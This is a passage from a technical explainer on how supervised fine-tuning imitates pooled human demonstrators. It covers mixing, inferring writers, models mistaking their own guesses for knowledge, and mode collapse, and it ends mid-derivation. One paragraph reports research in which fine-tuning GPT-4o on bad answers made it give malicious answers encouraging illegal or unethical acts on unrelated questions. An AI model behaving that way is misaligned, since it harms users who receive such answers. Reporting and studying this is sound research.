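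Their third test removed any inconsistency from the tool data by replacing the human demonstrations with ones from a trained policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, so several modes in the data can't fully explain its advantage. But the gap shrank to 8 points from 20 with the human data (78% to 58%), so some hidden inconsistency in the human demonstrations may have hurt regression.

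Pan and colleagues attribute flow's advantage to refining its answer in steps and training with added noise. To test this, they built a policy that makes a first prediction and then corrects it once, trained with squared error at both steps. During training, the second step receives the demonstrated action with a little noise added. The trained policy always gives the same action in the same situation, so it can't represent a choice between modes, yet it roughly matched flow.

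Some of Pan and colleagues' benchmarks use the data that Mandlekar and colleagues collected from one skilled operator and from six operators of mixed skill. The table gives Pan and colleagues' success rates in per cent, averaged over three network designs, for policies that received exact positions rather than camera images.

| Task | Operators | Regression | Flow | Two-step regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
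| Move can | One | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Move can | Six | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Place nut | One | 87 | 92 | 92 |
| Place nut | Six | 65 | 76 | 78 |
| Pass hammer | One | 50 | 69 | 68 |
| Pass hammer | Six | 14 | 34 | 40 |

The six operators' lower skill is a more likely reason than averaging for most of the decline. If averaging were the main problem, flow's lead over regression should grow when the six operators replace the single expert. It grew from 5 points to about 10 on the nut task, but stayed at about 20 on the hammer task. The two-step policy can't represent several modes, yet with the six operators it did at least as well as flow on every task.

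These results are weaker evidence about how much demonstrators differ than they might seem. Pan and colleagues suggest that modes are hard to find because the robot's observations are so detailed and the demonstrations so few. Two operators may have opposite habits, but if they never face nearly the same situation, the data contain no direct conflict. A regression policy can then go left in one situation and right in a slightly different one. On the kitchen tasks, regression completed the steps in about as many different orders as flow did. Such a policy chooses between the demonstrators' habits rather than averaging them, but its choice may depend on some irrelevant detail of the scene.

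Neither study varied the number of equally skilled demonstrators. More demonstrators would presumably produce more direct conflicts, especially if many of them demonstrated the same task from the same starting position. Datres and colleagues also leave open whether large datasets from real robots are as uniform as the simulated benchmarks.

### Whether language models average

The training objective doesn't force a language model to average, because no token lies halfway between "Yes" and "No". Suppose half of a group of writers advise lending a brother nothing and the other half advise lending him $1,000. A model trained to minimize squared error on the amounts would answer $500. A language model can give each of the writers' answers a probability of 0.5 and give $500 none, just as a classifier can put all its probability on the bins at −30 and +30.

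Cross-entropy penalises an answer in the middle, whereas squared error rewards it. If the model moves a fifth of its probability to $500, the probability of each written answer falls to 0.4, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

Producing text one token at a time doesn't force a blend either, because a model that has learned the pooled policy exactly will finish any refusal it starts. A less accurate model might start with "No" and go on to recommend written terms, which only the writers in favour of the loan had suggested. That answer is closer to the robot arm combining the shoulder angle of one arrangement with the elbow angle of another than to a true midpoint.

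Hedged answers are harder to classify. A model might reply that it depends on the family, and that lending half the sum could be a sensible compromise. If every demonstrator answered with a plain yes or no, this reply lies between their answers in meaning and no demonstrator gave it, so it counts as averaging in a looser sense. But a chatbot's hedging can have other causes. The model may be copying demonstrators who hedged, or it may have learned to hedge from general text before SFT or from demonstrations on other subjects. Preference optimisation, the later stage of training that makes popular responses more likely, could also favour replies that few people object to.

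The robot experiments can't show whether SFT itself causes such blending, and there are reasons to expect either result. The model may have to work out its reply about the brother from replies about friends and cousins. If those conflict, it may fall back on a hedge, because it can already write one easily. But when no demonstrator hedges, any probability the model gives to hedging raises its loss, so hedges should become rarer as training continues, at least on questions like those in the data.

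An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would collect only firm answers, train copies of the same model on different proportions of yes and no, and sample many replies to new questions at a temperature of 1. If SFT causes blending, hedged replies should be most common when the training answers are evenly divided and rare when they are unanimous. If blending comes from earlier training, the proportions should make little difference. The researchers would also have to judge whether the hedged replies were any good, because lending half the money may be reasonable advice, unlike steering halfway between left and right.

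## Mixing: each demonstrator reproduced in proportion

A language model can give each conflicting answer its own probability instead of blending them. Cross-entropy is lowest when each probability equals the share of demonstrators who gave that answer. If 40% of writers advise against lending money to a brother, the model with the lowest cross-entropy advises against it in 40% of its answers.

### Why the pooled policy scores best

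For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the share of the pool's replies that are $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to $y$. The expected cross-entropy has two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first part, the entropy of the replies, measures how varied they are, and training can't change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the pool's.

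The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number $z$, $\ln z \le z-1$, with equality only when $z=1$. Summing over the replies that occur in the pool,

$$\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right) \;=\; \sum_y q(y)-1 \;\le\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is the negative KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only when $q(y)=p(y)$ for every reply, that is, when the model matches the pooled policy exactly.

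The ten writers' replies have an entropy of 0.94. The model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to yes and 0.1 to each of the other replies has a cross-entropy of 1.26, so its KL divergence is 0.32.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) uses the same decomposition for behavioural cloning, where the replies are actions and the prompt is everything that has happened so far. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) calls the result of cloning several policies together "fictitious", because no such policy exists until someone makes the copy. For example, if each writer in the pool always repeats their own answer, none of them says yes half the time.

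Some of the remaining loss arises because the model isn't told who is writing. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) shows that one policy for everybody can score as well as a separate policy for each demonstrator only if all the demonstrators behave identically. If the ten writers never change their answers, a model given each writer's name could reduce its loss from 0.94 to zero.

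A real model comes close to the pooled policy only if it has enough demonstrations, a condition that *Ambient LLMs* (2026) notes. If 10% of a very large pool would reply carelessly, a random sample of ten replies has a 35% chance of containing no careless ones. In a sample of 1,000, their share will usually be between 8% and 12%. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the pool's probabilities, and training must stop before it starts to memorise individual examples. The program must then sample at a temperature of 1.

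### Tests of whether models keep the proportions

In *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated driving and robot tasks. Their method sorts the demonstrated movements into bins and trains a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to give each bin a probability. At each step the program draws a bin according to these probabilities and adds a learned correction to get the exact movement.

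The driving task had 100 demonstrations of going around a city block, half to the left and half to the right. In another task, a robot arm pushed a red block and a green block into two squares. A scripted controller produced 1,000 demonstrations, choosing at random which block to reach first and which square to push each block into. The table gives percentages of all test runs. Some pairs add up to less than 100 because some runs failed.

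| Choice | Demonstrations | Behavior Transformer | Plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive left / right | 50 / 50 | 34 / 64 | 0 / 98 |
| Reach red / green block first | 50 / 50 | 54 / 46 | 41 / 25 |
| Push red block to red / green square | 50 / 50 | 43 / 44 | 0 / 0 |
| Push green block to red / green square | 50 / 50 | 41 / 40 | 0 / 0 |

The Behavior Transformer came close to an even split in all the block choices. In about 100 drives, it went right nearly twice as often as left, a gap too large to attribute to chance. It still used both routes, whereas regression never drove left.

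In the third task, human demonstrators used virtual-reality headsets to control a robot in a simulated kitchen. In each of the 566 demonstrations they did four jobs, such as moving the kettle or opening a cabinet, in varying order. The entropy of the job sequences was 2.96 for the demonstrations and 2.47 for the Behavior Transformer, so the policy's sequences were less varied or less evenly spread. The comparison is rough, because the policy completed four jobs in only 44% of its runs.

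Shafiullah and colleagues trained the bin probabilities with focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty $-\ln q$ by $(1-q)^\gamma$ and so puts more weight on actions to which the model gives low probability. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that the best model under this loss doesn't generally match the true shares. With $\gamma = 2$, for example, an option that demonstrators chose 80% of the time would get a probability of only about 63%. Focal loss does recover an even split correctly, so it doesn't explain why the car favoured the right, but it could have distorted the kitchen sequences, where some choices were probably more common than others.

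In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of mixing in a language model. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and created simulated experts who each had some of the facts wrong. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs written by these experts. When the model completed sentences at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each expert had right. Conditions were good for mixing because many experts wrote about the same facts and their errors were independent.

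Widely used chat models have had much more training after SFT and may not keep to proportions even when asked. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when told to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30%, always chose the first.

### Rare faults return at their own rate

If a model has learned the ten writers' pooled policy, about 100 of every 1,000 answers to the question about the brother will repeat the false claim about the courts. The number will usually fall between 80 and 120. Training on more replies from the same pool won't lower the average, because the model will only learn the 10% rate more precisely.

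A much rarer fault can be hard to notice before release. Suppose one demonstration in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, and the model repeats it at that rate. A test with 200 prompts has an 82% chance of missing it, but a service that gives a million such answers a day will give the dangerous advice in about 1,000 of them.

Mixing also limits the model's average quality. If every reply is scored for quality, the model's average score on a prompt is the average of the demonstrators' scores, weighted by their shares. Zhang and colleagues prove that when all demonstrators have equal weight on every prompt, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best of them.

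This proportional rule covers only prompts like those in the training data. Bad demonstrations can also affect behaviour on unrelated subjects, where the relationship is less regular. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers with varying shares of bad ones. They then asked it 44 questions, most on other subjects, and counted answers that were malicious or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Such answers appeared once 25% of the answers in a health advice training set were wrong, but only once 75% were insecure in a computer code set. A pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters increased when only 5% of the training answers were bad, too few to produce any misbehaviour on the test. A language model had written the bad answers on request, so honest mistakes by people might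 have a different effect.

### Llama 2 and the move to comparisons

Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) described mixing as a practical problem in *Llama 2*. They had collected 27,540 demonstrations from outside vendors, with annotators writing both the prompts and the answers. They found that data from different vendors could produce models of markedly different quality. They also reported that even proficient annotators wrote in very different ways, and that the fine-tuned model learned this variety, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation".

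Touvron and colleagues also compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the fine-tuned model, and were surprised that the model's were often as good. Mixing would predict this. A model that has learned the pooled policy answers like a randomly chosen annotator, so its answer should be better than a given person's about as often as it is worse.

The Llama 2 team shifted more of their annotation effort to comparisons between model answers, and collected more than 1.4 million. They argued that people probably differ less when they judge answers than when they write them, and that someone can recognise a better answer than they could write. A reward model trained on the comparisons quickly learned to give poor answers low scores, and later versions of Llama 2 produced steadily fewer of the worst answers. But the paper doesn't compare the two methods on equal budgets, so it doesn't show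 how much of the improvement came from using comparisons and how much from collecting far more data.

In more recent reports, developers deal with bad demonstrations another way, by having a model write many of the answers and removing the poor ones before SFT. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a human-written prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. For mathematics, it also checked generated solutions against the correct final answer. Only a small part of the fine-tuning data was human-curated. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, describes generating new answers for most of its data sources and keeping only the answers that received the top score of 5 on all five measures of quality.

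The model trained on the surviving answers will still tend to copy them in proportion. If 10% of the generated answers are careless, and the filter removes 90% of those and none of the good ones, about 1.1% of the training set will be careless. The trained model should make careless errors at about that rate. But if the filter can't detect a certain mistake, all the answers containing it will remain, and they will make up a slightly larger share of the smaller set.

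Using one model to write the answers also makes the pool less varied. *SCAR* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers followed a consistent structure, while answers by many people varied more. When asked about sorting algorithms, the model consistently suggested standard ones such as merge sort, but some people suggested unusual ones such as Stooge sort, which is notoriously slow. Some of the lost variety may have been useful.

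### Who answers which prompts

The proof assumes that the model can learn the shares for each prompt, but most prompts in a demonstration set have only one answer. A model could then reach zero training loss by memorising each prompt with its answer, without learning how often the pool would say yes or no. Its response to a new prompt depends on which training prompts it treats as similar and who answered them.

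Chess has the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues assume in their theory that every player's policy covers every position, but after about move 15 most games have reached a position not in the data. They found that the model's internal representations reflected which side was winning, and took this as a sign that it could apply what it had learned to new positions.

The weights in the pooled policy therefore depend on how the developer distributes the work. If demonstrator $i$ writes $n_i$ answers, and a fraction $s_i(x)$ of them are about topic $x$, that person's weight on the topic is

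$$w_i(x)=\frac{n_i\,s_i(x)}{\sum_j n_j\,s_j(x)}.$$

Suppose two writers each answer 100 questions. One always tells the user to consult a professional, and the other never does. If each answers 50 questions about tax and 50 about family, the model should recommend a professional half the time on both topics. Now suppose the cautious writer answers 90 of the tax questions and 10 of the family ones, and the other writer answers the rest. The model should then recommend a professional in 90% of its tax answers and 10% of its family answers, although half the answers in the data are still cautious.

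A question about tax on a loan to a brother belongs to both topics. If the model treats it as three parts family and one part tax, it will recommend a professional with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. Real networks don't combine topics by such a simple formula, and a small change in wording might move the answer towards either writer's habits.

The effect of careless writers can be concentrated for the same reason. If one of ten writers is careless and the developer assigns prompts at random, about 10% of answers on each topic will be careless. If that writer instead gets all the questions about medicines, and these make up a tenth of the set, the overall rate is the same but every demonstration about medicines is careless. A random sample of the whole set would show the same error rate in both cases, so developers need to check each topic separately.

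Assigning prompts to people who know the subject can make the model better than any of its demonstrators, even at a temperature of 1. Suppose one writer is right on 90% of tax questions and 50% of family questions, and another is right on 50% of tax questions and 90% of family questions. Each is right 70% of the time on an even mix of questions, and so is a model trained on randomly assigned prompts. If each writer instead answers 90% of the questions in their stronger subject and 10% in the other, the model should be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. Reversing the assignment would lower this to 54%.

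Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be the average quality of their answers to prompt $x$. The model can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(w_a(x)-w_b(x))\big]>0,$$

where the average is over the prompts that users ask. In other words, each demonstrator must tend to supply more of the data where their answers are better.

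Abreu and colleagues also tested specialisation with simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model became more accurate as the experts kept more closely to subjects they knew, and with enough experts it was almost perfect. But the researchers generally used greedy decoding, so some of this accuracy may have come from choosing the most common answer.

Developers don't always control who answers what. Ouyang and colleagues let contractors skip very unclear prompts, so the people most willing to guess what the user meant probably answered more of these prompts. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, and someone who liked writing about cooking could have strongly influenced how the model answers questions about food.

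In robotics, demonstrators' actions affect which situations they face, so *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives each policy a weight that depends on the current state. For example, a skilled operator rarely drops the nut, so most demonstrations of picking it up again will come from clumsier operators. A robot that drops the nut will then mostly copy those clumsier operators, even if they supplied only a small part of the data.

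## Inferring which demonstrator to continue

A model can match the demonstrators' proportions at every step and still produce replies that no demonstrator would write. Suppose a brisk writer and a formal writer each supplied half of the data, and their wording would differ at each of the ten steps in a reply. If the model picked a writer at random for each step, the chance that the same writer supplied all ten would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so nearly every reply would mix the two styles.

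Write $y_{<t}$ for the text before token $t$. Mixing whole responses and mixing at each step give different probabilities for the same reply:

$$\sum_i w_i(x)\prod_t p_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \prod_t\sum_i w_i(x)\,p_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The expression on the left corresponds to picking one writer for the whole reply, and the one on the right to picking a writer again for every token. Each reply in the data has a single writer, so the expression on the left gives the lower cross-entropy.

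### The text so far as evidence

A language model can match whole replies while producing single tokens because it conditions on its own earlier output. The text so far is evidence of who is writing, and Bayes' rule turns each writer's original share into an updated weight, the posterior:

$$w_i(x,y_{<t})=\frac{w_i(x)\,p_i(y_{<t}\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j(x)\,p_j(y_{<t}\mid x)}.$$

The best prediction for the next token is the average of the writers' predictions, using these updated weights. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives exactly the response's probability under the mixture of writers. A network that minimises cross-entropy has to approximate the formula's results, even though nobody programs the formula into it.

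Suppose writers A and B start with equal weights, and each of the first five tokens is twice as likely under A. Those tokens raise the odds in favour of A to 32:1, so A's weight rises from 50% to 97%. The first few words are almost equally likely to come from either writer, and the rest of the reply follows whichever writer they favoured. It takes more evidence to favour a rare writer. If A wrote only 1% of the data, the same five tokens would raise A's weight to 24%, and ten such tokens to 91%.

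As a result, faults cluster. A spelling mistake early in a reply increases the weight the model gives to careless writers, which makes further mistakes more likely.

The wording of a prompt can shift the weights in the same way. Contractors wrote many of the InstructGPT prompts that they then answered, so a prompt's style was a clue to who wrote the reply. Suppose two writers contributed equally, and one typed 40% of their prompts in lower case and the other 10%. A lower-case prompt raises the first writer's weight from 50% to 80%. Users who type that way will then get more of that writer's opinions on unrelated subjects, such as family loans. If a developer had instead assigned customers' prompts to the writers at random, the wording would not indicate who wrote the reply.

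Real models seem to update more slowly than the formula implies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how a language model takes on a persona as its prompt gains example answers. For an ideal learner, each equally informative example would add the same amount to the log odds. The paper instead assumes, in line with earlier measurements, that the evidence from $N$ examples grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four times as many examples would provide only twice the evidence.

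### Playing strength inside chess models

Chess ratings measure players' strength, so researchers can use them to check whether a model has correctly inferred how strong a demonstrator is. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games. The models received bare lists of moves and learned only to predict the next character.

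Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. With activity from turns 25 to 35, the probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model. A probe on an untrained network of the same size was right 69.3% of the time, because even random connections pass on some information about the moves, so training added about 21 points.

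A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probe found, Karvonen averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Karvonen then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model played against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. The table gives the larger model's win rate in per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

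| Start of game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The posterior formula predicts the result in the second row. Random moves look like the work of weak players, and the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. A model that continues as the kind of player who would make those moves should play badly from then on. Adding the skill direction recovered about half of the lost win rate. The positions were also unlike those in ordinary games, which may explain some of the remaining loss.

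Evidence of a player's strength builds up slowly in normal play. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used separate statistical models for seven skill groups to guess a player's group from each side's first eight moves. The best accuracy was 31.7%, compared with 14% for a random guess. Many early moves belong to standard openings that players of all strengths know.

A model that imitates a weak player doesn't necessarily lose the knowledge it needs to play well. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that is given the player's rating and so doesn't have to infer it. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the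 model's final layer to choose the best move, training a separate version for each concept. On new positions at ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

The experiment shows that a model can make mistakes because of the demonstrator it is continuing, even when it is able to produce the right answer. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it used only positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest rating setting.

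### Policies with and without a memory

A robot policy that receives only the current situation can't infer the demonstrator from earlier behaviour. *DSSP* (2026) proves that access to the history never raises the lowest imitation loss a policy can reach, and lowers it when situations that look the same call for different actions. Two operators with different habits can create such a case by acting differently in the same scene.

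The experiments by Mandlekar and colleagues only partly fit this account. On the nut task, letting the policy see earlier moments raised success by about 5 points with one operator's data and by about 25 points with six operators' data. The gain should be larger with six if the history helps the policy tell operators apart. On the hammer task, however, the gain was 54 points in both cases. With only one operator to imitate, the history must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing which stage the task had reached.

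In practice, giving a policy more history can also make it perform worse. *Workspace Models* (2026) found that policies with access to the full history succeeded less often as the task required them to remember further back. One known fault is copycat behaviour, in which the policy repeats its last action. The conventional explanation, given in *BPP* (2026), is that policies rely on features of the history that account for the demonstrators' actions in training but mislead the robot when it acts on its own.

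### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

The posterior formula assumes that a demonstrator wrote the text so far, but when the model is in use, it has written much of that text itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can therefore treat its own randomly sampled outputs as evidence of something a demonstrator knew.

Suppose users often ask whether some small museum opens on Mondays, and half of such museums do. Eight in ten writers check the museum's website before they answer, and the other two guess. The training data contain the questions and answers but not the websites. When a writer says that the museum opens on Mondays, the answer is right 90% of the time, because the 80% who checked are always right and the 20% who guessed are right half the time.

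A user now asks about a museum that the model has no information about. If the model has learned the pooled policy, it outputs "open" with probability 0.5. It then continues as a writer who had said "open" would, perhaps by suggesting the best time to arrive. This later text reflects a 90% chance that the museum is open, but the chance is still 50%, because the model sampled "open" at random rather than getting it from a website.

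The user replies that the building looks dark, which is four times as likely if the museum is closed. If the chance that it is open was 50% before the reply, it should fall to 20%. If it was 90%, it should fall only to 69%, and the model may well keep its answer.

Ortega and colleagues correct the error by treating the model's own output as an intervention. Let $h$ be the hidden fact, $m$ the model's statement and $u$ the user's report. The two ways of updating are

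$$P(h\mid m,u)\propto P(h)\,P(m\mid h)\,P(u\mid h,m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(h\mid \mathrm{do}(m),u)\propto P(h)\,P(u\mid h,m).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(m)$ marks $m$ as something the model produced without information about $h$. The second formula leaves out $P(m\mid h)$, the probability that a demonstrator who knew the fact would have said $m$. In the museum case, the first formula gives odds of 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8 in favour of "open", which is the mistaken 69%. The second gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 20%.

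The same mistake can stop a model from learning by trial and error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out should divide those odds by three. A failed pull therefore doubles the odds, so the model becomes more confident in an arm each time that arm fails to pay out.

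The model that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. With the correction, it mostly pulled the best arm by the end of all three. These runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

The model should still treat its own words as evidence in some inferences. Ortega and colleagues point out that the right update depends on causal order. If an action comes first and settles the hidden variable, it is evidence about that variable. For example, a formal opening makes the reply a formal one, so the model should continue formally. If it ignored its own words when choosing a manner, it would go back to mixing writers at every step. But nothing the model writes affects whether the museum is open, so its words aren't evidence about that.

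Ordinary next-token training doesn't separate the two cases. Chat models receive markers that distinguish the assistant's text from the user's, but in SFT data a demonstrator wrote the assistant's text. A model therefore can't learn from the markers alone to discount text it has just generated.

### What the correction requires

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts first and an expert then reveals what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the episode continues from the model's own action. For example, a writer who knows the museum's hours might take over after the model has said "open" and add "Actually, I should check that".

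Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the model outputs "open" where the record has "closed", the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another record that begins with "open" doesn't help, because its writer was probably describing a museum that was open. Ortega and colleagues stress that even a dataset containing every possible conversation wouldn't solve this. The correction requires either further feedback or assumptions about what the demonstrators knew. The error is small, however, when the prompt or the user's later messages largely reveal the hidden fact.

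Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that a learner that trains on the results of its own actions can match the expert's average performance over a long period, provided that the feedback eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes. Such a learner may not need to consult an expert, because interacting with the environment can be enough. Learning from recordings alone does not carry this guarantee.

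In 2,000-step runs of the five-arm game, a small change in the noise in the expert's choices or in the feedback could turn a learner that matched the expert into one that picked an arm at random and never left it. Such a learner was right in only a fifth of games. Recordings of a more error-prone expert worked over a wider range of conditions. This makes sense because that expert's actions are weaker evidence, so the learner is less misled when it mistakes its own actions for the expert's.

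In two simulated running tasks, the expert saw a target speed that the learner had to infer. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made behavioural cloning worse but caused no sharp decline in DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested training a model on its own attempts at a game, which was to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed each time. The demonstrators knew the whole code, so they always opened the lock. A model trained on their games could learn only the ten fixed settings, yet it predicted success after guessing the other five.

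The researchers then let the model play, labelled its failed attempts as failures and trained it on the results. The gap between its predictions of success and the truth, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had learned to treat its choices as guesses, but it still had no way to determine the code. Reinforcement learning after SFT also trains a model on its own outputs, which Douglas and colleagues suggest is one reason it helps.

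They describe a related error that arises when the hidden fact is how good the demonstrator is. In a three-round game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later picks, and any other sequence loses. Suppose the demonstrators all pick at random, and a user asks a model trained on their games to play as a winner would. Only a third of the winning games in the data begin with a diamond, because most players who began that way picked a heart later and lost. The model therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always win after doing so. It plays as if a weaker player will make the remaining moves. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of diamond openings to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths, approaching 1.

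### Recovering demonstrators from unlabelled data

No method can recover individual demonstrators from single-choice replies if nothing links the replies, as with the two pools of ten writers described earlier. Knowing which replies came from the same writer helps, even if the writers stay anonymous. Two answers from the same writer will always agree if half the pool always says yes and the other half always says no, but they will agree only half the time if every writer decides by coin toss.

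More complicated pools require linking more answers from each writer. For example, a pool might have two types of writer, each with its own rate of saying yes to each of two questions, and a writer's answers might be independent once the type is fixed. This pool has five unknowns: the four rates and the share of one type. The four possible combinations of answers give only three independent frequencies, which are too few to determine the unknowns. With three questions there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which in most cases determine both types, although which type is labeled A remains arbitrary.

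One person chose all the words in a long reply, so the earlier words help predict the later ones. This is why a model can learn to continue a consistent writer without seeing any names. However, it may learn types of writer rather than individuals. It will treat two writers with the same habits as one, and a writer who is formal on some days and brisk on others as two. The earlier words can also help predict the later ones because they share a subject, whoever wrote them.

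The main hidden pattern in a dataset may have little to do with who produced it. In *LAR-MoE*, Rodriguez, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a surgical robot policy with 16 subnetworks on 120 demonstrations without labels for the phases of the task. The policy divided the data by stage of the operation. In a trial on pig tissue, it switched between subnetworks at about the same moments that a surgeon marked a new phase.

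Knowing which demonstrator each recording shows can let a learner infer things it otherwise couldn't. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) considers recordings that show what happened but not what the demonstrator did. For example, a video of a television changing channels can't show whether a viewer is using a remote control or the set is faulty. If the recordings name the viewers, and the channel changes more often for some than for others, the viewers' choices must be part of the cause. Schur proves that a learner can recover the hidden actions and their effects, though not what the actions are called, if there are at least as many demonstrators as kinds of action and the demonstrators' habits differ enough.

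Even when a model can tell demonstrators apart, researchers may need labels to find out what it has learned. Karvonen used the players' recorded ratings as labels to train the probe that found the model's estimate of their strength.

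## Mode collapse: one manner crowds out the rest

Over many users, a model should give each kind of reply about as often as the pool did, even if it works out which demonstrator it is continuing. Many chatbots fall well short of this. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, mentions the well-known complaint that ChatGPT could produce only a handful of jokes.

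Researchers call this mode collapse, a term borrowed from work on older image generators, which could become more repetitive the longer they trained. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) applied the term to language models after an analysis of 4,374 generated stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories were more generic and repetitive than those of earlier OpenAI models, and they didn't seem to change when the prompt specified a different author.

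### Measuring collapse against the demonstrations

A model has collapsed if it produces fewer kinds of response than its target data contain, or produces them in less even proportions. If all the demonstrators gave the same advice, a model that repeats it to everyone hasn't collapsed.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure collapse with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the data:

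$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2, \qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)},$$

where $p$ gives the shares in the data and $q$ the model's probabilities. A collision ratio $R$ above 1 indicates collapse, and one below 1 means that the model is more varied than its data. At a ratio of 2, the model has in effect half as many choices as the data.

For the ten writers' replies about lending to a brother, $C(p)$ is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. The table shows the ratio for several models that might result.

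| Model | Yes | No | Careless | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the pool | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Matches the pool, sampled at temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| Drops only the careless reply | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 1.21 |
| Nearly drops the refusals | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.94 |
| Gives all three equally | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

The second model has learned the right shares, and raising the temperature to 1 brings them back. The third has lost only a false claim, which is an improvement. Their ratios are almost the same, so a measurement of variety is hard to interpret without knowing the sampling temperature and which answers disappeared. A poor copy can also have a ratio of 1, as would a model that output the false claim half the time and "yes" only a tenth of the time.

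### How fine-tuning can lose variety

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the pooled policy, so a model that collapses relative to its data must not have reached that optimum. Several recent papers nevertheless attribute collapse to SFT itself. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) says that cross-entropy often induces mode collapse, and *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) calls the loss of diversity an inherent characteristic of the standard procedure.

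Skobelev and colleagues work out what happens when it does. Suppose a developer repeats the fine-tuning many times, each time with a fresh sample of demonstrations and a new random seed. Let $b(y)$ be the bias, the difference between the average probability that these models give to response $y$ and its true share $p(y)$. The expected ratio is then

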